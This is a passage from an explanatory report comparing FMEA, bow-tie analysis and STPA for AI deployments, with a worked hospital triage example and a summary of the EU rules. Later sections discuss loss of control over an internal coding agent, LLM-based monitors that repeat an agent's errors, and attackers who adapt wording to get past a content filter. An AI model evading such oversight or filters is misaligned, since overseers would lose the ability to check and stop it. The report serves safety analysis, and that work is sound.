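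However, HAZOP could not have outperformed STPA in this comparison, because the test incident was one that the HAZOP team had already missed. Suppose HAZOP and STPA each catch 90% of serious flaws, and which flaws they miss is a matter of chance. Among the flaws that HAZOP misses, STPA would still catch 90%, while HAZOP would by definition catch none. A researcher who picked incidents from plants that had relied on STPA would get the opposite result. The fertilizer plant case shows that STPA can find a serious flaw that a competent HAZOP overlooks, but not which method overlooks more flaws.

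The evidence also covers only one incident, and the people reporting it have ties to STPA. Leveson developed the method, and her article's garbled reference to the study appears to list John Thomas, co-author of the STPA Handbook, as an author.

Aviation regulators have tried a similar test on several systems. Thomas and Van Houdt (2024), in *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety*, describe a project for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). About 20 FAA specialists took part, along with experts from NASA, the European and Brazilian regulators and the United Nations' aviation agency. *Regulator Evaluations of STPA in Aviation* (2025) explains that they took a short course and then applied STPA to real systems already approved through the standard process. A separate team collected records of problems with those systems in service, which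 the participants saw only after finishing their analyses.

Thomas and Van Houdt report that the participants found real flaws that professional teams using existing methods had overlooked. Keeping the records separate makes this result more credible than an analysis of a well-known accident. But the main text presents the results as findings from surveys and discussions. It doesn't give the number of recorded problems the participants found or missed, or how many of the other problems they warned about never occurred. The selection problem probably applies here too, since the standard process has usually missed a flaw that first appears in service.

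Most participants also believed that STPA would have caught the problems with the Boeing 737 MAX more reliably than current practice. Their opinion was informed, but the causes of the two crashes were public by then. Thomas and Van Houdt acknowledge that the project did not apply STPA to a full certification and that its findings are not the official position of any of the agencies. The lead author is the same John Thomas, and Van Houdt was one of the project's sponsors at the FAA.

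### Skill and allegiance

The results of a hazard analysis depend heavily on who does it. Sulaman and colleagues cite earlier work showing that two analysts can reach different results from the same information. In their study, one person did the STPA and another did the FMEA, so nobody can tell how much of the difference came from the methods and how much from the analysts. If both analysts had been twice as thorough, their hazard lists might have overlapped almost completely or not much more than before.

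Experts disagree about how much skill STPA requires. Sulaman and colleagues call it a simple method that doesn't need very experienced analysts. Thomas and Van Houdt say that a team typically needs a facilitator with years of practice on large projects, and that success is limited without one. They add that the change of mindset is often the biggest hurdle for people used to other methods. Leveson complains that in published comparisons of STPA with HAZOP, experts usually do the HAZOP and beginners do the STPA.

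*Quality Control for RealWorld STPA* (2026) supports the more demanding view. It describes an audit of an STPA project that was not producing the expected results. The auditors compared the project with a 2025 SAE standard that sets out the steps and products of an STPA. They also reviewed the control structures, unsafe control actions and scenarios, and interviewed the people involved. They found clear gaps in the strategy and in how the team had carried out the method. The audit took place largely because an influential person in the organisation happened to know STPA, so other weak analyses may well go unnoticed.

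Inexperience can explain a poor result, but if supporters of STPA blame every disappointing STPA on the analysts, no comparison can count against the method. The solution is for somebody to judge, before seeing a team's findings, whether the team followed its method properly. The SAE standard makes this possible for STPA, and the FMEA and HAZOP teams would need an equivalent check. A reply titled *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, on a mailing list for safety engineers, points out that teams using the older methods have traditionally had no reliable way to tell whether a completed FMEA or fault tree is adequate. The writer thinks engineers could do much better by improving these methods gradually, without having to learn a new model of accidents.

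Most of the favourable comparisons come from people with some connection to STPA, as Sulaman and colleagues noted in 2017 about earlier comparisons with FMEA and similar methods. Leveson co-wrote two favourable studies. One, of a Japanese cargo spacecraft, concluded that STPA found every cause in the existing fault trees as well as others. The other, of a procedure for changing altitude over oceans, identified 19 safety requirements that were missing from the official analyses. Merrett and colleagues presented their comparison at a European workshop on the theory behind STPA. The study by Sulaman and colleagues has perhaps the most balanced authorship, with one author who had published on STPA and another who had long used FMEA, and it is also the one that found similar results for the two methods. A single small study can't establish that ties to STPA affected the other results, but the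 pattern is a reason to treat them with caution.

The same thing happens with other methods. Sulaman and colleagues describe an experiment that compared FMEA with misuse cases, in which analysts write down how people could use a system wrongly. One of the two experimenters had helped to propose misuse cases. They concluded that misuse cases were easier to use and better for problems in how people interact with a system, while FMEA was better for problems in its inner workings.

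Researchers can favour a method without being dishonest. They will probably apply a method they know well better than the alternative, and may choose a system that suits it. They also make many small decisions about which entries to count and which match. A fairer comparison would have several teams for each method and include incidents whether or not an earlier analysis had caught them. An editor would rewrite all the entries in the same format, so independent judges could decide which ones anticipated an incident without knowing which method had produced them. The judges would also need to count the false alarms and the hours each team spent.

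## Studies that applied the methods to AI

*Beyond the ML Model*, by Rismani and colleagues, comes closest to comparing the methods on AI. It applied FMEA and STPA, but not bow-tie analysis, to text-to-image software. The other evidence comes mostly from interviews about what developers think of the methods and the obstacles to using them.

### FMEA and STPA on a text-to-image product

Rismani and colleagues wanted to know whether the two methods, unchanged, would reveal social and ethical problems. They interviewed eight people who had developed, evaluated or released text-to-image models, and ran workshops with 15 artists from six countries who used such models. The team had no detailed information about the inner workings of any particular model.

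The study covered three stages: preparing the training data, combining the image model with filters in a product, and a filmmaker using that product to plan a video for a client. The lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on each of the six analyses, and three co-authors commented on drafts.

| Stage | FMEA covered | Failure modes | STPA covered | Unsafe control actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data processing | 6 filtering steps | 22 | 4 of 6 control actions | 22 |
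| Product integration | 3 models | 14 | 6 control actions | 16 |
| Use by a filmmaker | 3 of 7 steps | 11 | 3 control actions | 9 |
| Total | | 47 | | 47 |

The equal totals are a coincidence, because the counts depend on how much of each stage the analysts chose to cover. They did not intend either list to be exhaustive. At the same rate, covering all seven of the filmmaker's steps would have produced about 26 failure modes instead of 11, and covering all six control actions in data processing would have produced 33 unsafe control actions instead of 22.

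Using both methods, Rismani and colleagues found that a filter meant to remove non-English text could also remove English words that are new or used only by some social groups. New words often come from marginalised groups, so the model might be unable to draw what artists from those groups describe. They knew of no earlier public discussion of this problem.

STPA also drew attention to the people who decide what the filters should do. The company's responsible-AI team might send its filtering requirements to the product team too late for anyone to build the filters. The training data could then be low-quality, harmful or not diverse enough, the three hazards the analysts had defined for this stage.

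The FMEA nearly found the same problem. In one row, sensitive data enters the training set because nobody had required a filter for it. The row doesn't cover who should have set the requirement, or when, because the FMEA analyzed the filters as steps, but not the decisions behind them. An FMEA team could cover this by adding "set the filtering requirements" as a step. The row had the lowest RPN of the three published for that filter, so a team working in RPN order would have reached it after the other two.

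At the integration stage, the STPA diagram showed that the product team adjusted the image model without seeing results from the filter the responsible-AI team had designed for finished images. The product team could therefore set the wrong limits on what the model may draw. The FMEA gave more detail about how the filters could fail. For example, a filter on users' requests might not work on Arabic written in Latin letters.

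In the filmmaking stage, the STPA included the client, who might give late or overly restrictive instructions, and the public who would watch the video. The FMEA focused on the filmmaker and the software, with failures such as being unable to enter a request in one's native language. This difference is weak evidence about the methods because the full list of FMEA steps included showing the storyboard to the client and responding to feedback, but the analysts left those steps out to keep the exercise simple.

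Some entries in both lists would need rewriting before anyone could act on them. In one FMEA row, the artist selects an image that could harm an audience, but the recorded effect is dissatisfaction with the images. In the STPA list, one unsafe control action is that the filmmaker enters prompts that don't create very interesting images, which describes an outcome instead of the context that would make the action unsafe.

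### How far the text-to-image results can be trusted

One person led both analyses, so differences in analyst skill can't explain the results, though they might in the car study by Sulaman and colleagues. However, findings from whichever analysis came first could have carried over to the second, which might be why both lists include the filtered English words.

None of the authors had ten years' experience in safety engineering, although four had used FMEA and STPA in training or industry. The developers and artists supplied information but did not take part in the analyses. Rismani and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and acknowledge that they did not complete a full FMEA or STPA.

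Nobody checked whether the predicted problems later occurred. The findings were compared with published research and news reports, which confirmed that some of the problems were already known. That comparison can't show whether the apparently new problems are real, or which problems both methods missed.

Readers can't check much of the comparison either. The published tables contain only 28 of the 94 entries. The supplement is supposed to contain full lists of unsafe control actions, but the list for product integration has only eight of the 16, and the list for data processing is a copy of that list. Rismani and colleagues also give the combined number of failures and hazards as "50+", without saying how many entries in the two lists matched.

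In 2023, Rismani and colleagues favoured neither method. They found FMEA especially thorough for examining a process, and STPA good at showing how interactions between parts could fail. They suggested that the people who run a process could do its FMEA themselves, while an STPA needs somebody who knows how the teams and models fit together. In a later account of developing PHASE, their adaptation of STPA, they instead describe STPA as the more structured way to identify sources of harm, including those that arise from how a company organises its work. The late filtering requirement supports the point about company organisation, but it is a single finding, and a broader FMEA might have included it.

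### First impressions from 30 practitioners

For their earlier study, *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies between June and August 2022. All of them assessed, managed or researched the social and ethical risks of machine learning, and only two were engineers. The interviewer spent about five minutes introducing each method, using a car tyre to explain FMEA and a new surgical technique to explain STPA. A discussion of about ten minutes followed. The order of the methods alternated between interviews so that it would not favour either one.

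Participants thought both methods would bring structure to work that was often improvised. They liked FMEA's ordered steps, and a few noticed that it resembled exercises they already used to imagine how a product might cause harm. FMEA also matched a familiar way of thinking. One researcher said that people want to know that X causes Y and Y causes Z so they can intervene at one of those points.

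Participants liked that STPA starts from the people affected and what they could lose. They also valued seeing how a model fits into a larger decision, and found STPA's four ways a command can be unsafe useful. But they expected STPA to need more training because its ideas were less familiar, and one programme manager thought it would need more coordination between teams and subject experts. Participants wanted concrete evidence that STPA worked before they would explore it.

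In the text-to-image study, an FMEA and an STPA of the same stage each took 10 to 12 hours, but one person led both, and the information had already been collected. In a company, much of the effort of STPA would probably go into teaching people the method and getting several teams to agree on who controls what. Some obstacles would apply to either method. A product manager thought companies would have to hire a new type of person and change what they reward, since product teams gain more from launching a feature than from delaying it to look for harm.

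Participants also found that FMEA gives little help in thinking about how people interact with a system, and they wanted its "effect" column to specify who suffers the effect. They worried that STPA would reduce social relationships to commands and feedback, which would sometimes misrepresent them. Several had trouble seeing how to divide a large model into functions for FMEA or draw a control structure of its internals for STPA. One researcher, discussing their existing work, said that nobody could tell whether some serious concerns were 10% or 90% likely. An FMEA team would face the same difficulty when scoring occurrence.

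Another doubt was whether either method could work for a system with no defined use, or with many uses, such as a large language model. An FMEA team can't rate the severity of a wrong answer without knowing whether the user wants a recipe or a drug dose. An STPA team wouldn't know which people to put in the diagram. This is mainly a problem for companies that develop general models. The hospital knows who reads its messages and what could happen if they are late, even if the vendor's model has many other uses. The interviews took place before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and systems with no fixed use have become far more common since.

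The interviews recorded whether the methods sounded useful to participants but did not test their usefulness. Participants had no expertise in safety engineering and did not complete an analysis, and the interviews were too short for proper feedback on loss scenarios, the last step of STPA. Most participants worked for large multinational companies and lived in North America. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) cites the study as evidence that FMEA and STPA could help in principle, but adds that it is unclear whether anyone had used them in practice.

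### Why teams struggle to use them

An earlier, smaller study, *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic, 2022), also asked what companies do. Martelaro and colleagues approached 37 people and interviewed eight for 30 minutes each: four in industry, three consultants and a university instructor. Two participants asked to see the questions beforehand to make sure they could get approval to answer, which suggests that the subject is sensitive. A company that records a hazard may find it harder to deny responsibility later, and the study reports that this has discouraged some organisations from looking for hazards.

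Only one participant described a formal, tracked process inside their company, and keeping pace with development was difficult. Teams mostly recorded hazards in spreadsheets, which they had to update by hand. One company knew about specialised software but wouldn't pay for it. Another participant had invented a hazard analysis method and tried it at a company, which appreciated the thinking but found the method too complicated for its schedule. Another complained that the work never ends, because a team has to start again as soon as it finishes.

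The interviews also suggest problems specific to STPA and FMEA. One consultant's client struggled to train and support its staff in STPA. Analysts could have difficulty breaking an AI system into components, especially if they did not understand its algorithms, and this would hinder a component FMEA. Either analysis would be worse if the team left out people with relevant knowledge. One team usually excluded a designer from these discussions "because he doesn't have AI in his title", although a designer might know more than the engineers about how users misunderstand a product.

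The study had only eight participants, recruited through personal connections and referrals, so it can identify obstacles but not show how common they are. Its report of trouble with STPA is a second-hand account of one client, and nobody measured whether FMEA would have been easier for the same staff. However, *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which builds on STPA for software that uses machine learning, cites earlier research that found STPA potentially useful but too slow for rapid development, and found that developers often lack the necessary expertise.

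### Bow-ties drawn by developers of AI agents

The largest set of bow-ties by AI developers comes from *The Perils of Agency*, which used them in interviews with 35 developers at IBM about the risks of their AI agents. Each developer ranked five risks relevant to their product, then chose one that their team had already tried to reduce and placed it at the centre of a bow-tie on an online whiteboard. They then added causes, preventive controls, consequences and protective controls. The interviewer asked what difficulties and trade-offs each control had caused.

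The researchers analysed only the controls. Fourteen developers added checks, often using another AI model, on whether the agent did its task correctly. Eleven filtered the data entering or leaving the agent, and seven had people confirm, approve or revise its actions. Fifteen made the agent less adaptable, for example by replacing some of its choices with a fixed workflow. This could make a product safer but less useful, a tension found throughout the study.

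Seventeen developers worried that their controls were inconsistent, since many of the controls also relied on language models. A model that checks an agent might make the same mistakes as the agent, a risk that also applies to the hospital's second language model. One developer relied on a disclaimer and called it a "crappy solution". The disclaimer would not count as a barrier under CCPS's rules, but the interviewer asked for any controls, "technical or non-technical", and the protocol did not include a check against such rules.

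The parts that developers left blank could have been just as useful, because a bow-tie should show which causes have no control. However, *The Perils of Agency* doesn't report how many causes or consequences lacked a control, and it includes only one completed diagram, as an example.

The study therefore doesn't test bow-tie analysis, and the researchers didn't intend it to. Because the developers chose risks they had already worked on, the diagrams mainly recorded what their teams knew. A test would need a second group to list causes and controls without a diagram, and someone to judge which group had overlooked more. Some of the risks the developers ranked also make poor top events. For example, "lack of AI agent transparency" is a lasting condition with no clear moment at which control is lost, unlike an agent calling the wrong software tool.

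The developers paid most attention to risks that threatened their product's success, such as inaccurate results and security failures, and less to wider harms such as job losses. A bow-tie would not correct this imbalance, because it covers only the top event the team chooses.

### What is still missing

Other bow-ties for AI are mostly hypothetical. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue for general-purpose AI, illustrates bow-tie analysis with a model that tells someone how to make a bioweapon. It distinguishes STPA from bow-tie analysis by STPA's focus on interactions between components, but this distinction is part of its description of the methods, not a trial result.

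*ReSonAte* is still the best test of a bow-tie on AI, using a simulated self-driving car. But it tested the risk calculation, not whether analysts find more causes with a bow-tie than with FMEA or STPA.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to apply all three methods to the same AI system. Touzet and colleagues come closest, with examples of all three for advanced AI, but each example uses a different invented case. The examples illustrate each method's output but can't be used to compare what the methods would find in the same case.

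Recent work on language models tends to use a single method. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to software that uses a language model to carry out hazard analyses. The controllers include the model, the program that validates its output and an on-call engineer. The hazards include the software emailing a report that still contains validation errors, and someone tampering with the system description to steer the analysis. These are useful warnings for teams that use such software. The main difference from classical STPA, which the paper presents as never raising these hazards, is that the analysts are studying their own tools instead of the usual aircraft or medical device. An FMEA of the same software might also find many of these hazards.

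Other studies use AI to help do the analysis. *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Nair, Court and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four language models could add to experts' list of failure modes for a radiotherapy planning workflow. Such suggestions could eventually reduce the time problem that Martelaro and colleagues described, but the study does not test how well FMEA works on language models.

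The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists STPA among methods for analysing AI risks and describes risk management for general-purpose AI as nascent. It cites several applications of STPA to AI, which show that researchers are interested in the method but not that it finds more hazards than the alternatives.

A fair test might be easier to run on some AI deployments than on aircraft, because the results arrive sooner. Before launch, the hospital could ask separate teams to do an FMEA, a bow-tie and an STPA, and seal their findings. Its nurses eventually read every message, so they would find the urgent ones the system missed. At six a week, the hospital would have about 156 misses to examine after six months, along with any delays in the flagged queue. Independent reviewers could then work out the causes and check which teams had anticipated them. They would need to count distinct causes,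 since a hundred missed messages might all result from the same kind of vague wording.

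## Matching the method to the deployment

The three analyses of the hospital cover the same model, nurses and messages, but they don't find the same problems.

| Problem | FMEA by component | Bow-tie on the routine queue | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model misses a vaguely worded message | Row with an RPN of 252 | Cause with two barriers against it | Unsafe control action by the model |
| Translation drops a negation | Row with an RPN of 144 | Cause that defeats three of the four barriers | Reason for a false belief about the patient |
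| Queue display goes blank | Row with an RPN of 42 | Outside the diagram | Missing feedback to the nurse manager |
| Board lowers the threshold and overloads the nurses | No row | Outside the diagram | Loss scenario that includes the board's mistaken belief |
| Manager moves the spot-check nurse on a busy day | No row | Weakness of a barrier, with an owner | Appears only if the team draws the spot check as a control action |
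| Patient needs help after the model misses a message | No row | Two recovery barriers and an estimate of how often they fail | General constraint that staff must find out and arrange care |

The overload is the largest of these problems, with about 66 urgent messages read late each week, and only the STPA includes it. The bow-tie covers only the routine queue. The broader top event, which counts any urgent message left unread for more than an hour, would include the overload, but a team has little reason to choose that wording unless somebody already suspects that nurses are reading flagged messages late.

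The component FMEA has no row for the overload because no component fails. An FMEA of the process can include it if the team lists "nurse reads flagged message within an hour" as a step. Even then, the team could underrate it. The severity is 9, as for the other delays. With 66 late messages in 10,000, the occurrence score is 5, and the detection score might be 3 because the nurse manager can see the backlog. That would give an RPN of 135, compared with 189 for urgent messages that the model misses at the new threshold and 144 for dropped negations. The overload would rank last, although it delays 66 urgent messages a week and the other two failures together delay about two. Action Priority does better because it rates all three High.

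Only the bow-tie shows in any detail what protects a patient after the model misses a message. The hospital example includes an overload by design, so this comparison illustrates what each format can record but isn't evidence that STPA finds more.

### Seven questions, in order

The early questions can rule a method out, and the later ones help a team choose between the methods that remain.

1. What decision will the analysis inform? An engineer who has to decide which faults to fix first needs an FMEA. A bow-tie suits a manager who must judge whether the safeguards against a known danger are good enough and who looks after them. STPA suits a board or design team that is deciding what to require of people and software before it builds or changes something. If nobody can name the decision, the analysis will probably end up on a shelf.

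2. Is there a design to break down? If the hospital has decided only to "use AI to sort messages", an FMEA team has nothing to put in its rows. An STPA team can start from what each person and program will be responsible for. A lighter alternative is preliminary hazard analysis, which Touzet and colleagues describe as an early exercise that uses checklists and expert judgement to identify the main areas of concern.

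3. Can the team name one event that it dreads? A bow-tie needs one. "The chatbot gives a customer somebody else's address" works. "The service becomes less fair" needs a measurable limit first. A team with fifteen such events would need fifteen diagrams, which is a sign that another method may be quicker.

4. Could the loss happen with every part working as intended? A team can test this in one meeting. Its members suppose that every component meets its specification and everyone follows instructions, then try to tell a story that still ends in the loss. If that is easy, they need STPA. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025), which concerns control rooms for ships, draws a similar line. It calls fault trees especially effective for systems that consist mainly of hardware, and STPA especially well suited to software and complex interactions. Most sociotechnical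 systems will produce some such stories, so the team should also ask whether they affect the decision in question 1.

5. Does somebody have to rank the findings? FMEA has a ranking built in, and a bow-tie with good failure rates can show which cause contributes most. If the hospital can afford only three improvements this year, it will need more than STPA's unranked list.

6. How much time and skill does the team have? Koessler and Schuett advise AI companies to start with a bow-tie, which is simple, and to use STPA to expand on complex issues because it takes time to learn and apply. That is sensible for a danger the team already understands. At the hospital it could go wrong, because the team would draw the routine queue, find it simple, and never learn that the complex issue was in the other queue. The meeting in question 4 is a cheap protection against this.

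7. Does a law, standard or customer prescribe a method? This question comes last because a prescribed method is only a minimum. A supplier whose customer demands an FMEA has to deliver one, but can still carry out an STPA if question 4 calls for it.

### What the rules require

Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act obliges providers of high-risk systems to identify, estimate and evaluate foreseeable risks, but doesn't prescribe any of the three methods or another technique. Those rules do not apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that an amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026 and extended the deadlines. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, which include deciding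 who receives public benefits, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI embedded in regulated products.

A harmonised standard could eventually settle the choice in practice, because under the Act a system that meets such a standard is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. So far, the EU has published one, which Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) identifies as EN 18286:2026, covering quality management. The other standards are still in development after the standards bodies missed two deadlines. A team that chooses a method now should write down its reasons, in case a later standard requires something different.

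The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* sets out the commitments in a voluntary code of practice for providers of the most capable general-purpose models. Signatories follow a structured process to identify risks, write scenarios for them, and then model and estimate each one. The commitments do not name a hazard analysis method. The code's safety chapter, reproduced in *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), adds that signatories will often need at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a less advanced one can conclusively rule out the risk.

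That wording doesn't settle the choice either. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code doesn't define the state of the art and that experts have not agreed on what it is. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists both the bow-tie and STPA as example methods and warns that not every method will suit every developer or deployer. A company could defend choosing either method, but could not say that the code requires it. The chapter also covers only model providers, so it places no duty on the hospital.

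Industry standards and contracts can be stricter. Carmakers expect FMEAs from their suppliers, often in the format of the joint 2019 handbook. Medical device makers generally follow ISO 14971, a risk management standard that requires a documented process but lets them choose the technique.

### What goes wrong with generative AI

Records of past incidents can help a team decide what its analysis has to cover. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, classified the causes of 499 publicly reported incidents. An incident can appear in more than one row here:

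| Where the failure arose | Incidents | Most common type |
|---|---|---|
| Use | 301 | Malicious use (198) |
| Development and evaluation | 118 | Hallucination, in which a model presents false information as fact (56) |
| Design | 112 | Problematic collection or use of data (86) |
| Release | 9 | Use that the developer had not anticipated (6) |

About 60% of the incidents involved a failure in how someone used the system. An FMEA that covered only the model's technical performance would mostly address development and evaluation failures, which appear in under a quarter of the incidents. Some incidents required two failures. In several court cases, for example, a model invented information and the user presented it without checking. An FMEA would probably list these failures in separate rows. A bow-tie would show the check as a barrier, and an STPA team would ask why the user believed the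 model.

Most of the incidents harmed people who were not using the system, such as someone whose face appeared in a fake video. An FMEA team that considers only effects on users would miss these harms, and so would an STPA team that lists only users and staff as stakeholders.

The figures are a poor guide to how often something will go wrong in a particular deployment. Li and colleagues warn that the public probably over-reports sensational cases such as deepfakes, while companies have little reason to report problems they find during development. Malicious use was the most common failure for systems that produce images, audio or video, whereas hallucination was prevalent for text. In an earlier study of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI, most harms were not malicious and fell on the person using the system. The hospital could use these studies to check its list of affected people,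 but not to fill in its occurrence scores.

### Six deployments

These recommendations are starting points that follow from the seven questions. No study has tested them.

| Deployment | Start with | What would change the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Data pipeline | FMEA of the process | Several teams set its requirements |
| Classifier inside a medical device | FMEA of the device's functions | Staff reorganise their work around its output |
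| Public benefits system | STPA | The agency only needs to check its safeguards against one known error |
| Customer chatbot | Bow-tie | The chatbot can take actions, such as issuing refunds |
| Team of software agents | STPA | The agents always work in the same fixed order |
| General-purpose model with misuse risks | Bow-tie for each serious misuse | The concern is how the company decides on releases |

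A data pipeline suits an FMEA because its steps run in a known order and its staff know how each one goes wrong. For example, a step that removes duplicate records could miss some or merge the records of two patients who share a name. Staff can count both errors in a sample and rank them. They should also include decisions as steps, such as how to define a duplicate. If those definitions come from several teams that rarely talk to each other, an STPA will show more.

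The medical device could be software that flags suspected strokes on brain scans so that a specialist reads them first. The maker can test each function on scans with known diagnoses and rank the failures by type of patient or scanner. Hardware also matters because a faulty connection can delay an alert. Koessler and Schuett left out techniques from hardware reliability because they expected hardware failures to be much less critical for catastrophic AI risks, but that reason doesn't apply to this device. At the hospital that buys the device, if specialists always read flagged scans first, a stroke that the software misses may wait longer than it would have without the device. This delay could happen even if the device meets its specification, so the hospital needs an STPA of how its specialists work.

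A public benefits system can also do harm when every part works. Suppose a model flags 1,000 claims a month as suspicious, the agency stops payment while caseworkers investigate, and 800 of the claims prove valid. The model may still find fraud far more often than random checks would, and the caseworkers are following the rules. If managers receive reports only on the money saved, they will see a success while 800 people a month go without income. An STPA would reveal that nobody tells the managers about these people. Before a design exists, the agency could do a preliminary hazard analysis. Touzet and colleagues give an example for public services in which the broad hazards are bias, harm to privacy and loss of public trust.

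A company with a customer chatbot can usually name the few events it fears most, and a small team can draw a bow-tie for each. If the feared event is the chatbot revealing another customer's address, the diagram will show whether anything besides the chatbot's instructions prevents it. Denying the chatbot access to other customers' records is a much better barrier than instructions, because it works however someone phrases the question. If the chatbot can issue refunds or close accounts, it is a controller, and the company should use STPA to consider when each of those actions would be unsafe.

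An STPA team will find much to analyze in software agents that direct each other. Suppose one agent orders more stock whenever sales rise, and another cuts prices whenever the warehouse is full. The first orders too much, the second cuts prices, sales rise, and the first orders more. Each agent does its job, but the company buys more and more goods to sell at a loss. An FMEA or a single bow-tie would have no natural place for this loop. STPA is harder to apply when agents may pass tasks to new agents, because a diagram of who commands whom can quickly go out of date. The team can instead draw which agents are allowed to command which others, and have software block any other command.

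A bow-tie is practical for a general-purpose model because the developer can often name the misuse it fears, even though it doesn't know what each user wants. Threat modelling, which maps who might attack or misuse a system and how, can supply the causes, and Bengio and colleagues report that numerous AI developers already use it. An FMEA is harder to fill in because, as Jackson and colleagues note, classical risk assessment assumes people can specify in advance how a system will fail, whereas these models work in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the error. STPA is more useful for analysing the developer's own control over the model. Koessler and Schuett think it will probably help more with controlling AI systems than with aligning them, or giving them the right aims.

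### The case for setting FMEA and bow-ties aside

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) goes further and rejects FMEA and bow-ties for a whole class of deployment. It studies a generic AI developer, based on public documents, that uses its own coding agent internally. The paper addresses a loss of control in which people can no longer reliably check, reverse or stop the AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

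In their view, bow-tie analysis traces harm to the failure of individual parts and assumes a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have. They considered FMEA less suited to risks from interactions between components. They also rejected quantitative modelling, partly because there has been no catastrophic loss of control from which to estimate a base rate.

They used STPA and two other methods. STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis) searches a system's written description for missing controllers, responsibilities and feedback. FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method) examines how ordinary variation in people's work can combine to cause harm. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) also argues for this family of methods, on the grounds that an analyst can study how the system around a model could turn its behaviour into harm, even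 though researchers can't yet fully explain what happens inside the model.

The governance findings came from STECA. Developers' published safety frameworks described important actions, such as assessing catastrophic risks and pausing a deployment, without naming who carries them out, and described rules that restrict the AI without naming who keeps them up to date. They also assigned the authority to expand a deployment but did not specify who could scale it back. Carlucci and colleagues stress that these are gaps in public documents and that companies may have filled them internally.

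Signatories to the EU code must already fill such gaps. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), they must allocate responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, and describe the allocation in their safety frameworks. However, they have to publish only summaries of those frameworks, and only where necessary, so outsiders may still be unable to see who is responsible.

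Carlucci and colleagues had good reasons to choose STPA for a gradual loss of control, but weaker reasons to reject the other methods. They cite a review by Koessler and Schuett, who endorse bow-tie analysis more strongly than STPA and whose objection about complex interactions doesn't rule out bow-ties for AI developers in general. An internal deployment also has sudden dangers with an obvious top event, such as an agent deleting a company's main database.

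A bow-tie might even have revealed part of the governance problem. A good bow-tie names an owner for every barrier, so a team that drew "pause the deployment" as a barrier would have had to leave the owner blank. An FMEA team that listed "update the access rules" as a step would also have had to ask who does it.

Carlucci and colleagues were also uneven in how they selected methods. They objected to HAZOP partly because it doesn't suit the analysis of adversaries, yet they acknowledge that FRAM assumes nobody is deliberately working against the controls. They did not try the methods they rejected, so their study can't show what those methods would have missed. They also chose not to rank their findings because they had no operational data. A company with its own incident records would still have to rank the findings, and could use an FMEA or a bow-tie to help.

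### Where all three methods fall short

Slow change is hard to catch with any method that looks for a failure, an event or an unsafe command. Suppose the hospital's patients send 3% more messages each month and the model flags the same share of them. Flagged messages rise from 600 a week to more than the nurses' limit of 1,000 after 18 months, although no single month looks unusual. An STPA team that counted flagged messages and set a warning at 90% of capacity would be alerted four months earlier.

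Several safeguards weakening together are harder to notice. Managers might grant exceptions to the staffing rule, nurses might override the model less often, and the software lead might skip a monthly review. Each change seems reasonable, and all of them respond to the same pressure to save time. FRAM is meant for this kind of drift, and Carlucci and colleagues used it to describe a similar pattern at their generic developer. But a FRAM analyst should observe how people actually work, and Carlucci and colleagues had only public descriptions, so they could not confirm that the drift occurs. Incident databases don't provide the missing evidence either. Li and colleagues point out that these databases define an incident as a single event, so harms that build up over months or years rarely appear.

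Estimates based on past failures are less reliable when adversaries adapt. Suppose a filter blocks 99% of harmful requests. If the attempts are independent, someone who makes 100 has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Touzet and colleagues explain, using phishing as their example, that real attackers learn from their first 100 failures when they design the next attempt. The true chance is therefore higher, and an attacker who finds a wording that works can use it again. STPA avoids this misleading estimate, but it covers only the attacks the team imagined. Red teaming helps because testers can adapt to the system, but Bengio and colleagues caution that a red team's failure to find a risk doesn't mean the risk is low.

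None of the three methods can establish whether an organisation should deploy a system at all, because each starts from a system that somebody intends to build or run. Deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable requires a limit on risk and a comparison with the alternatives. The EU code makes this decision a separate commitment. According to the Future of Life Institute, signatories must set criteria for acceptable risk and then decide whether to proceed with developing, releasing or using the model. Touzet and colleagues leave the level of acceptable risk to policymakers, since it depends on values as well as evidence.

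The hospital's bow-tie suggests that missed messages would harm a patient about once every six weeks. The safety board can't tell from this figure alone whether to switch the model on. If nurses used to read messages in order of arrival, and the delays harmed a patient every week, the model would be a large improvement. If a staffed phone line for urgent symptoms would harm fewer patients at a similar cost, the hospital should open the phone line.

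## Combining the methods and checking the result

A team that uses more than one method can save work by reusing findings from one in another. A hazard from an STPA can become the top event of a bow-tie, a barrier in the bow-tie can become an item in an FMEA, and a failure mode in the FMEA can become a cause in an STPA loss scenario. The *STPA Handbook* explains that STPA includes component failures among the causes of accidents, which makes the last of these steps possible.

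### One finding through three methods

The hospital's overload shows what each hand-off adds. The STPA traced the overload to the safety board lowering the threshold and linked it to hazard H1 (an urgent message going unread for more than an hour). It also proposed a daily count of late messages.

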